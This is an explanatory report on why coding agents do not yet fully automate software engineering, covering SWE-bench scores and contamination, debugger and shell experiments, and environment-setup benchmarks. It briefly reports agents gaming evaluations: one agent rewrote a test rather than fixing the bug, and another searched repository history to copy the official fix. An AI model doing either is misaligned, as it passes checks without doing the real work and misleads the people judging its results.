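# What keeps AI from fully automating software engineering: developer tools, large codebases and changing libraries

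## What does software engineering involve, and how much can AI already do?

Software engineering is the work of creating computer programs that people depend on and keeping them working for as long as anyone uses them (maintenance). Besides writing new code, engineers read other people's code, test it, trace faults to their causes (debugging), review each other's changes, turn source code into a program that runs (building), put that program on the machines where people use it (deployment), and move old code to newer languages or components (migration).

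Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do a growing share of this work. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop, issuing commands and reading the results. The best agents now fix nearly all the bugs in a standard collection from well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. But people still do much of the work of building and maintaining software. Three proposed reasons for this have more to do with what surrounds the code than with writing it. Agents must work through developers' tools and systems. They must understand codebases (the whole source code of a product or organization) that are too large to read at once. They must also write code that uses libraries (reusable code, usually written by other people) that keep changing.

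### One bug, from report to release

Django, a free toolkit for building websites in the Python language, checks that usernames contain only letters, digits and a few signs such as @ and +. Somebody noticed that the check accepted a name with an invisible line break at its end. The check used a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break. The fix changed two lines in one file, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

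Getting two such lines to users takes far more steps than typing them. A project like Django keeps its files in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. The bug report arrives as an issue, a public note describing the fault. A developer reads the code to find where Django checks usernames, a step called localization, and finds the flaw in two separate checks, one for English letters only and one for letters of any alphabet. The developer then writes a test, a few lines of code that give the checker a name with a trailing line break and signal a failure if the checker accepts it. The test fails on the old code and passes once the flaw is fixed. The developer submits the test and the fix together as a pull request, a proposal to change the repository. This triggers continuous integration (CI), in which servers build the project and run all its tests, so that developers learn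 early if the fix breaks something elsewhere. Another developer reviews the change and merges it, and the maintainers, who look after the project, later publish a numbered release.

Engineers whose website uses Django then have to install the new release. Django is one of the site's dependencies, the packages it needs to run. The project declares the exact release it uses, called the pinned version, and the fix reaches visitors once someone raises that number, runs the site's own tests and deploys the result. The upgrade also includes every other change in the new release. Occasionally one of these is a breaking change, which renames part of the library's API (the functions it offers, with their names and parameters) or makes it behave differently, so that code that used to work fails. Even the username fix changes behaviour slightly, because an existing account whose name ends in a line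 break would now fail the check.

Other jobs are much larger. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from one version of the programming language Scala to the next that took a year, partly because some libraries did not work with the new version. It also cites the more than 220 billion lines of code that companies still run in COBOL, a mainframe-era language. COBOL programmers are becoming scarce, which gives companies a reason to switch to a modern language such as Java, but many stay with COBOL because the code is so extensive and intricate. Software also depends on configuration files, build scripts, access tokens and accounts with outside services. Each of these is usually simple, but getting it right requires knowing the particular application.

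### From language model to coding agent

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are word fragments. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The model cannot open a file or run a test on its own, so the software around it, called a harness, does this for it. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, such as a command to search the repository for the word "username". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. On the Django bug, an agent might search for the checker, print the file, try out a name with a line break, edit both patterns, run the tests and stop.

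Harnesses can be very simple. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's record of model scores on a well-known coding test, uses a harness that gives the model a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying changes, and shows it after every turn how many tokens it has left. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a similar record from a testing company, uses a harness with only a command line.

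The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation each time, and the total number of tokens the model reads grows with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call carries 50,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together carry 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 1.3 million. Totals of about this size are normal. Vals AI recorded an average of 1.09 million tokens per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

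The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of bugs in an early harness built around fetching relevant files, and 28.3% in a more elaborate one.

### What stood in the way in 2025

In March 2025, Gu and colleagues described what separated such systems from an AI software engineer. They sort tasks by three measures, including scope and logical complexity. Scope ranges from a single function, to a whole file or class, to an entire project. Logical complexity is the amount of reasoning a solution takes. A program that stores and displays records ranks low, most programming-interview puzzles rank in the middle, and a large program that must safely do many things at once ranks high. Tasks often rank high on one of these two measures and low on the other. For example, renaming a function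 used in a thousand files takes little reasoning but requires changing all of those files.

The remaining measure is how much a person intervenes. At low autonomy, a person writes the program and lets the AI fill in small pieces. At medium autonomy, the person and the AI work out goals and changes together. At high autonomy, the AI identifies what needs to change, writes the code and tests, and involves a person only when necessary or for a final check.

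Gu, Jain and colleagues describe a high level of automation in which humans would still decide what to build and how to settle difficult trade-offs, such as speed against readability, while AI took over most of the routine effort. In *Position* (2025), the version of their paper that appeared that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that full automation remained "a significant challenge".

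Of the nine challenges on their list, four correspond to the three limits:

- **Tools.** Under "effective tool usage", an agent has to choose a tool such as a debugger, decide when to use it, operate it and act on its output.
- **Large codebases.** Two challenges belong here. "Large scope and long contexts" covers code that does not fit into the context window, along with the difficulty of retrieving the right parts. "Semantic understanding of codebases" is the problem of grasping how the parts work together once the model has them.
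- **Changing libraries.** Under "library and API version updates", a model must work out which version a project uses and then write code for that version.

Their challenge of low-resource languages and specialized libraries is closely related to the problem of changing libraries, because a model's training data contained little or nothing about either a company's private library or a library released last month. The other four challenges are weak benchmarks, collaboration with people, long-range planning of a program's design, and problems of high logical complexity.

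These categories overlap. As an example for collaboration, Gu and colleagues cite an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, that requested support for a new file format. Developers usually write both a reader and a writer for a format, but the models that attempted the task wrote only the reader. The vague request could explain the omission, but so could the models' limited grasp of the codebase, since a model that understood it better would have picked up the convention from how it handles other formats.

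Gu and colleagues also warned that several of the challenges they described might be partly or entirely resolved within a few months. More than a year and a half has passed, and scores on the field's best-known test have changed substantially.

### SWE-bench, from 2% to 97%

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built that test from real repairs. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, installed without errors and turned at least one failing test into a passing one. That left 2,294 tasks, including the Django username bug. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix edits 33 lines.

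For each task, the model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the human fix, and it must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The model does not see the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Those that failed before the fix and passed after it show whether the patch repairs the fault, and those that passed both before and after show whether the rest of the program still works. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

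Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out some files, and the model wrote its patch in a single pass rather than working as an agent. When given exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it still resolved only 4.8%.

By August 2024 the leading agents had reached 20% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected that the test caused some of the failures. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem and, together with the SWE-bench team, published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the full one.

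| Date | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2, no agent loop) |
| August 2024 | Full SWE-bench | 20% (leading agents) |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| About August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% (best reported) |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% (best reported) |
| September 2026 | Verified | 97.00% (Claude Opus 5, command line only) |

The rows come from different harnesses, so small differences between them mean little. Vals AI used the same harness for most of its runs, which makes its scores more comparable. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 76.4%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00%. Much of the improvement came on harder tasks. On the 42 tasks that developers judged would take one to four hours, the success rate rose from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, solved all 42, and its average cost across the whole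 benchmark was ten cents a task. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI had already abandoned SWE-bench Verified by then. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) gives two reasons.

One is that many of the remaining tasks were defective despite the earlier screening. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests load a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function a different name.

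The other reason is contamination, which means the models had seen the problems and their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over as many as 15 turns, and all three could reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions. Given only the identifier of the username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned the core of the bug report and the two-line fix, including the new pattern and the line numbers. Contamination was probably a minor problem in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on tasks from before that year as on later ones. But OpenAI had warned of likely contamination when it launched the Verified set.

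The 97% score is strange given the audit's results. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, but a model that scores 97% fails only 15. Claude Opus 5 must therefore have passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Epoch AI, which labels the benchmark "flawed", estimates a lower error rate of 5 to 10%, but 97% is higher than even that estimate would suggest. The newest models may remember the answers or have become good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or the audit may have been too severe. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. This is a good argument for the rule Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, that every leaderboard must publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

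### What a high score leaves open

Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the progress. The 12 projects have been public for years, and weaker models presumably trained on much of the same code, yet several models in the Vals AI record score below 50%. Using only a command line, the best agents of 2026 can find the right place in a repository of several hundred thousand lines and write a fix that passes the project's tests.

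Project maintainers may still reject a patch that passes the tests. In a study described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to judge 296 AI-written patches, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, some for poor style and a fair number because the patch did not fix the problem. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had actually adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may have shrunk since. More recently, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested thirteen current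 models and found that more capable ones write more secure and more maintainable code, though not more efficient code. Leading agents still produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from a security benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified also removes most of the difficulties behind the three limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated computing environment where the testers have already installed suitable versions of the project's dependencies, so the agent does not have to get the project running or upgrade it to a new release. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the repository's later history because it contains the answer. The repositories are fairly large but the changes are small, and reviewers judged that 455 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. OpenAI recommended replacing the test with *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and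 colleagues, 2025), which has longer tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private. Neither test has the agent review a colleague's change, deploy a release or find out from a customer what the program should do.

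## Which tools do coding agents use, and do they need a debugger?

An engineer can fix the Django username bug with just a search command, an editor and a way to run the tests. For other bugs, engineers use more specialized tools. A profiler measures where a running program spends its time, and a static analyzer looks for mistakes in code without running it. A debugger pauses a running program so that the engineer can look at the values it holds at that point. In March 2025, Gu and colleagues wrote that most AI coding systems did not call such tools. Some earlier systems automatically ran the code or a linter (a simple static analyzer) and passed the output to the model, so the model did not choose what to run.

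### Four decisions

Gu and colleagues describe effective tool use as deciding which tool to use, when and how to use it, and how to interpret its output. These decisions depend on the task. For a simple bug, comparing a function's inputs with its outputs may be enough, while a complex one may justify a debugger. If the agent already knows which function is at fault, it should step through only that function.

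Their example is CSI, a tool for measuring performance. When a compiler turns source code into a runnable program, CSI inserts hooks, which are points where the program also runs measuring code that the engineer has written. Hooks can go at the start and end of a function, or wherever the program reads or writes memory. To speed up a slow program with CSI, an agent has to learn CSI's API, place hooks around the function it suspects of causing the delay, read the resulting profile, and judge whether that function could run faster. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil the rest. If the agent places hooks around the wrong function, for example, the measurements will be accurate but won't help it speed up the program.

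### Why the shell became the general tool

A harness can offer the same abilities in many forms. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced the term agent-computer interface for the commands a model can issue and the format of the results. Its agent had dedicated commands for searching, viewing and editing files, based on the idea that models do better with clear, simple commands. Other harnesses offer little besides a shell, a text command line for starting any program on the machine. An agent can use the shell to search files with a command such as grep, run the tests, and write and run its own scripts. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, counted three contradictory claims about whether editor-style commands, the shell or a tool for running code matters most.

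*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces that gave a coding agent much the same abilities, and found that each of three models solved about the same share of bug-fixing tasks whichever interface it used. One interface had only a shell. Four others each added one thing to the shell: dedicated commands for searching, viewing and editing; a search tool that takes plain-English queries; a notepad; or a tool for recording hypotheses. In the sixth, the agent wrote blocks of Python instead of shell commands. Each model attempted 65 tasks ten times with each interface, for a total of 11,700 runs.

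Reliability and token use did change. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, dedicated commands raised the estimated chance of solving a task in nine out of nine attempts from 2.0% to 9.4%, probably because the model made fewer malformed commands and broken edits. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same figure rose only from 25.2% to 28.3%, and the dedicated commands used more tokens because the agent took several turns to do what it would otherwise have done in one shell command. Python blocks, which also pack many operations into one turn, cut the number of steps by 41.6% and the tokens by 56.3%. The notepad and the hypothesis tool had little effect, since models mostly wrote in them what they would have written anyway.

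So a strong model loses little when it has only a shell, which fits the 97% that Claude Opus 5 scored on SWE-bench Verified with that setup. Training may also influence how agents use tools. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) lists possible reasons why agents that can choose their tools mostly run grep: the command is common in the text models learn from, it works in any repository without setup, and it returns results immediately. These are hypotheses, ranked by how likely they seemed beforehand. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* raises the possibility that an agent trained on recorded sessions memorizes the patterns of one interface without learning what the tools do in general.

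Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) had a similar problem in *Pdb or Not to Be*. Models kept calling the harness's editing tool, `replace_text`, by other plausible names such as `search_replace`. Accepting those names as well eliminated the failed calls. The shell also had a drawback, because in an early run an agent used it to search the repository's history, found the official fix and applied it. The researchers then deleted the history and put a guard on commands that could reach it.

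### What a debugger adds

Engineers routinely use debuggers and agents rarely do, so the debugger is a good test of whether agents need more than a shell. With a debugger, an engineer can stop the program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, then inspect variables, see which functions called which, and move forward one line at a time. The alternative is print debugging, which means adding a line that prints a value, rerunning the program, reading the output, and repeating.

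*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) compares an agent that has a debugger with one that doesn't on a bug in Faker, a Python library that generates made-up data. A user asked for a random date with an upper limit of one week ago, and the library crashed. A function deep inside the library should have returned the current time, but in some cases it returned 1 January 1970. Computers commonly count time in seconds from that date, so a week earlier came out as a negative number that later code could not handle. The agent without a debugger repeatedly added print statements, never found the cause, and ended up rewriting the test. The agent with a debugger stepped through the code and saw the year 1970. One print statement in the right place would have shown the same thing, so the debugger's value depends on whether it gets agents to the right place more often.

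In early tests, whether a debugger helped depended on the model. In *debug-gym*, Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) gave agents tools to view files, rewrite code and run the tests, then repeated the experiment with Python's standard debugger, pdb, added. On SWE-bench-Lite, a subset of 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4o dropped from 19.1% to 17.2%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Newer models, including some trained to reason at length before they answer, gained a lot. o1-preview rose from 10.7% to 30.2%, o3-mini from 8.5% to 22.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 37.2% to 48.4%. When agents got pdb only after trying five rewrites, even GPT-4o improved, to 23.6%.

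The baseline agent in this experiment had no shell, though, so it could run the tests but not its own scripts. Since pdb accepts arbitrary Python, some of the gain may have come from letting the agent run its own code rather than from breakpoints.

*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two agents, one that investigates with a debugger and one that writes the fix. The investigating agent can also change a value while the program is paused. If it suspects that a missing step has left a variable unprocessed, it can process the variable by hand, let the program continue and see whether the error goes away, all without editing a file. On short programs with bugs written by models, *InspectCoder* repaired 5% to 60% more than the strongest competing method, relative to that method's own score. Its performance depended heavily on a layer of software that keeps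 track of the debugging session and clears used breakpoints. When the agent used pdb directly instead, the repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%. The models of 2025 evidently had trouble with the third decision, how to operate the tool.

### Finding faults by reading the code

Models have since become much better at working out what code does without running it. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting the output of 3- to 13-line Python functions, earlier models scored 46 to 81% and recent reasoning models score 93 to 98%. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to ask whether debuggers still help.

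The researchers made 610 faulty programs by copying solutions to puzzles on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and changing one expression in each copy. In a program that finds the largest profit from buying and selling a share, they changed a minus sign to a plus. Because the models may well have seen the original solutions in training, the researchers made another 3,022 programs by rewriting the faulty ones in five ways that leave their behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables, adding useless code or restructuring loops. Three models from autumn 2026 had to name the faulty line: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the open model Qwen 3.8. Each model tried every program twice under each of three conditions, for a total of 65,376 runs. In the first condition, the models had no tools. In the second, they could choose to run scripts or use an interactive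 debugger. In the third, they had the same tools and were told to gather evidence with them before answering.

Without tools, Luna found 96.7% of the faults in the rewritten programs, Qwen found 97.9% and Sol found 99.9%. Telling the models to use the tools multiplied the number of tokens by 14.7 to 27. It did not change Sol's score, but it raised Luna's by 2.1 points and Qwen's by 1.3, which removed over 60% of the errors those two models had made. Many of those errors involved conditions that the rewriting had wrapped in a double negation. The models mistook these conditions for the planted fault, but running the program shows that they work as intended.

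When the tools were optional, agents used the interactive debugger in 0.2 to 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a short script instead, and Luna usually answered without any tool. Luna still kept 1.5 points of its 2.1-point gain, and Qwen kept all of its gain. For faults like these, most of the benefit seems to come from running the code, and stepping through it adds little. Using a stronger model helped more than running or stepping through the code. Sol without tools was more accurate than Luna with the debugger, and took about 5 seconds per fault, compared with 47 for Luna.

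But these programs are very short. The typical original solution has 8 lines for an easy puzzle and 19 for a hard one, while the average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines. Each program contains exactly one fault, on one line, and comes with a precise description of what it should do. A model can read all of this and trace the program from start to finish. Daxerer and colleagues caution against extending their results to projects with many files, where the relevant values may not fit into the context window.

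### Shell against debugger in real repositories

Magnuson and colleagues ran the comparison on repositories of realistic size, using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent had a shell, and the other had pdb instead, plus a restricted way to run Python for setup. Both had the same tools for navigating, editing and testing, and both could read the tests, which the official benchmark doesn't allow. In pilot runs, the debugger agent often edited files without ever looking at the program's state, so the researchers locked its editing tool until it had run a debugger command successfully. Two open models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, attempted every task three times with each agent.

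The shell agent did better with both models. Nemotron solved 56.7% of the tasks with the shell and 49.6% with the debugger, and GPT-OSS solved 56.7% and 40.3%.

The debugger could still be worth having if it solved tasks that the shell agent could not. One run of each agent is not enough to show this, because the same agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails on the next. The pilot had only one run per agent, and in it Nemotron's debugger agent came out slightly ahead. In single runs, each agent solves some tasks that the other misses, but two runs of the shell agent also solve somewhat different tasks. One shell run plus one debugger run should therefore be compared with two shell runs.

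The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs solves the task. Suppose an agent has made n runs and c of them succeeded. If we pick k of those runs at random, we can do so in C(n, k) ways, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The agent failed n − c times, so C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. The estimate is

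pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For the mixed pair, we draw one run from each agent. A random run of the shell agent is a failure with probability (n − c₁)/n, and one of the debugger agent with probability (n − c₂)/n. The draws are independent, so we can multiply these to get the probability that both fail:

cross-agent pass@2 = 1 − (n − c₁)(n − c₂) / n²

With more agents, the product gets one more factor for each.

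On a task that the shell agent solved in two of three runs and the debugger agent in one of three, the estimate for two shell runs is 1, because no pair of shell runs consists of two failures. For a mixed pair it is 1 − (1 × 2)/9 = 7/9, and for two debugger runs it is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

An estimate of 1 from three runs can be too high for a single task, but the estimates are correct on average. If the shell agent's true success rate were 2/3, the probability of at least one success in two runs would be 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9. If we repeated the three runs many times, the estimates would average exactly 8/9. The cross-agent estimate is also correct on average, because the expected value of (n − c)/n is an agent's true failure rate, and for independent agents the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. An average over 500 tasks is therefore a fair basis for comparison.

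A mixed pair wins when the two agents are good at different things. Imagine two tasks, one that only the shell agent can solve and one that only the debugger agent can solve. Two shell runs would solve one of them, and a mixed pair would solve both. The measurements look quite different from this:

| Runs | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| One shell run | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One debugger run | 49.6% | 40.3% |
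| Two shell runs | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| One of each | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| Two debugger runs | 55.9% | 47.8% |

For both models, adding a second run of the shell agent solved more tasks than adding a run of the debugger agent, partly because the debugger agent had no shell. Magnuson and colleagues also tested an agent with both tools. It solved 58.1% and 57.9% of the tasks, barely more than the shell agent. Pairing one run of this agent with one run of the shell agent solved 65.6% and 66.3%, about one percentage point more than two runs of the agent with both tools. Any effect of the debugger itself is therefore small here.

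Neither model is close to the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one might get more out of pdb. Nemotron's developers had also used SWE-bench Verified as a source of training material, which may have given the model practice with the shell on these same tasks. SWE-PDB, which trained models to use the debugger, reports better results after training.

### Handing the debugger to a second agent

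Garg and Huang got much better results with Debug2Fix, in which only a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, uses the debugger. The main agent asks it questions, such as what value a variable has at a certain line during a certain test. The subagent runs the debugger for up to 25 steps and returns a short answer with its evidence. A single command builds the project, starts the test and attaches the debugger, because separate commands for these steps had often failed. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case for debugging tools that give agents a high-level summary of a program's state.

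The main experiment used 186 bugs from Java projects:

| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger commands for the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent, no editing before its first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Debugger commands alone made no difference to two models and lowered the third's score, much as in the experiment with both tools on SWE-bench Verified. The main agent called a debugger command in only 9% of tasks. With both the subagent and the editing lock, all three models gained about 10 to 13 points, and Haiku scored higher than Sonnet did without them.

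In Garg and Huang's tests on 400 Python tasks without the lock, models that called the subagent more often gained more. GPT-5 called it in 61% of tasks and gained 5.0 points, while Sonnet called it in 8% and gained 0.8. The subagent made the debugger easy to operate, but the main agent still had to decide to call the subagent.

It's hard to tell how much of the Java result is due to the debugger. The largest improvement for each model came from the lock, which forces the agent to investigate before it changes anything. No setup forced the agent to investigate without the debugger, for example by running a script before its first edit. The subagent also uses a lot of extra computation. GPT-5 went from 347,000 tokens per task to nearly a million, counting both agents, and the baseline had no chance to use that many. Each setup was run only once, although a gain of this size in all three models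 is unlikely to be chance. When Magnuson and colleagues tried a subagent modelled on Debug2Fix in their Python pilot, it did worse than the plain shell agent with both models, 52.4% against 55.6% and 53.8% against 58.4%, again from single runs. Perhaps debuggers are more useful in Java, where the project has to be recompiled after every new print statement.

Garg and Huang also looked at 50 bugs that GPT-5 failed to fix despite consulting the subagent. In 18 of them, the debugger never started properly, usually because the project would not build or the test would not run. In 17, the subagent gave a correct answer but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix. In those cases the main agent failed at the fourth decision, what to make of the output, which a better debugger would not prevent.

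### Other tools, and bugs that nobody has reported

A language server is a background program that analyses code in a particular language and reports, for example, where a function is defined or which lines use it. Editors use language servers to let a programmer jump from a function's name to its definition. *SWE-Master* (2026) explains that Microsoft's Language Server Protocol gives all language servers a common format for requests and responses, so an agent can use them too. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has six language-server tools, two for finding code and four for editing it.

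Unlike the repackaged shell commands that Xu and colleagues tested, a language server provides information that grep cannot. A text search for a function called `save` also turns up comments and unrelated functions with the same name. However, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* names three practical obstacles: the server may be hard to install, the queries it supports may be too limited, and every edit can put its index of the code out of date. The server may also miss uses of a function that are determined only while the program runs. Agents already fix many bugs with a shell alone, so a language server seems more likely to save tokens, or to help with changes that touch many files, than to raise scores on single bugs.

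The debugger experiments don't cover profilers or static analyzers. An agent with a shell can run many of these tools from the command line, but it still has to recognize when one is worth running. A failing test shows the agent that a result is wrong, but a slow program can pass every test, so test results may not prompt the agent to run a profiler.

The experiments also include few of the failures for which engineers most need to see a program's state, such as those that appear only after hours of running or depend on timing. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. A print statement or a breakpoint can shift the timing enough to hide the fault. DebugHarness, a system for repairing security flaws in C and C++ programs, avoids this problem by combining a debugger with deterministic replay, which repeats a program's run exactly. The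 ten scripts that Yuan and colleagues designed to make a debugger useful include race conditions, but they average 40 lines, and o1-preview fixed all ten without a debugger. In SWE-bench Verified, only 22 of the 500 official fixes change three or more files. It is still unclear how much a debugger would help an agent find faults of this kind in large systems.

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody had already noticed that something was wrong. In the 200 tasks of *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), an agent must find and fix the problems that users would run into in a working web application without that help. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. Given a detailed description of the bug instead, all five agents tested passed about 96%. The agents could repair a fault once they knew about it, but they often failed to find it. If an application silently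 loses some of its sign-ups, for example, there may be no error message or failing test to start from. An agent has to use simple tools to open the application, sign up as a user would and check whether the entry is still there.

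## Can an agent get an unfamiliar project to run?

In many of Garg and Huang's failed repairs, the debugger was no use because the program wouldn't start. An agent therefore has to begin with environment setup, which means installing and configuring everything a project needs to build, run and pass its tests. Until setup works, the agent can read and edit code but learns little from tests, because a missing package makes a test fail just as a bug does.

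SWE-bench's testers got the projects running in advance. People find this setup hard too. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 63% of developers named inappropriate installation instructions as a common problem. AI companies have their own reason to automate setup, since they can use projects that run to train coding agents.

### One setup, step by step

*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's attempt to set up DataHub, an open-source project. DataHub combines Java services, Python tools and a web frontend that needs Node, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser.

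An agent usually begins with the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies. The list is often incomplete. It may name every Python package but leave out the compiler that one of them needs. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvAgent* that projects scatter their requirements over the README (the introductory notes), the manifest, build scripts, CI settings and even code comments, and that these may contradict each other.

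Then the agent chooses a version of each language. In the DataHub attempt, it installed Node 17 with its seventh command, without an error. But Node 17 comes with OpenSSL 3, a cryptography library that has dropped an old hashing method the frontend's build tool still needed. The error appeared only at the fourteenth command, when the agent checked the frontend. By then it had installed the frontend's packages using the wrong version of Node.

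Instructions can also be wrong. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the READMEs of working projects, such as stating that Python 3.6 was sufficient when the project required 3.8. Agents could often locate the errors but struggled to fix them.

System packages, which the whole machine shares, come next. A Rust project may fail to build because a minimal Linux system lacks one small file, `libgcc_s.so.1`, which a single command can install. The fix is harder when the machine's version of glibc, the basic C library of most Linux systems, is too old for a ready-made package. The agent may then have to switch to a newer Linux release and start again.

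Two packages may also need different versions of a third. Some package managers record a working combination in a lock file, but that can fail too. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FHEMPY, a Python extension for smart homes. The package manager Poetry reported a conflict among the locked versions. The agent in the setup system Repo2Run repeated similar commands, then switched to pip, a simpler installer. The installed versions drifted from the locked ones, which caused a series of new errors.

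Finally, the agent runs the tests, but the results can mislead. The test suite may silently skip tests when an optional package is missing. Other tests fail because the project has a bug, which installing packages won't fix.

### How often agents succeed

Eliseeva and colleagues built the largest of four benchmarks for this task. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) starts the agent on a bare Linux system and includes tasks with databases and background services. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a research paper, the paper's code and a new cloud machine. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces AES-Bench, which covers nine programming languages.

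| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench | 329 Python and 665 Java or Kotlin repositories | No missing imports (Python), or the project compiles (Java, Kotlin) | 6.69% and 29.47% (GPT-4o, 2025) |
| SetupBench | 93, of which 54 are repositories | A fixed command succeeds | 57.4% of repositories (2025), 68.5 to 75.9% per run (GPT-5.4, 2026) |
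| AES-Bench | 112 project versions | The tests run to the end, even if some fail | 75.0% (EnvPilot) |
| DeployBench | 51 setups of research code | An experiment from the paper runs and gives the expected output | 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

EnvBench scores are low partly because Eliseeva and colleagues dropped the 62 Python and 309 Java or Kotlin repositories that a simple script with fixed rules could set up, which left only the harder ones.

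Arora and colleagues used SetupBench to test OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with several models. Depending on the model, it set up 20.0 to 53.3% of the databases, and 38 to 89% of its actions were unnecessary compared with the best a person could do. It also made changes that did not persist, so a colleague who took over the machine might find the setup broken.

Li and colleagues report a much higher score on the 54 repositories, 90.7% with GPT-5.4, but they count a repository as solved if any of three runs succeeds. All three runs succeeded on only 25 of the 54. Repeating a setup costs only about 30 cents a task, but it helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

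DeployBench is harder. Of its 51 tasks, 22 need a graphics processor, but the machines come without graphics drivers. Five require building a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ten use code from 2011 to 2018. One of these ten, a storage system called SILT, relies on functions that a library has since removed. GPT-5.3-Codex got it running by writing a 52-line adapter and changing eight other files, which is as much programming as installation. Wang and colleagues showed that every task is possible by writing a setup script for each that passes their checks.

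The models in these results date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the best current models would probably score higher. It is uncertain how much higher, because DeployBench also gave agents only 10 to 60 minutes per task.

### Setups that only look finished

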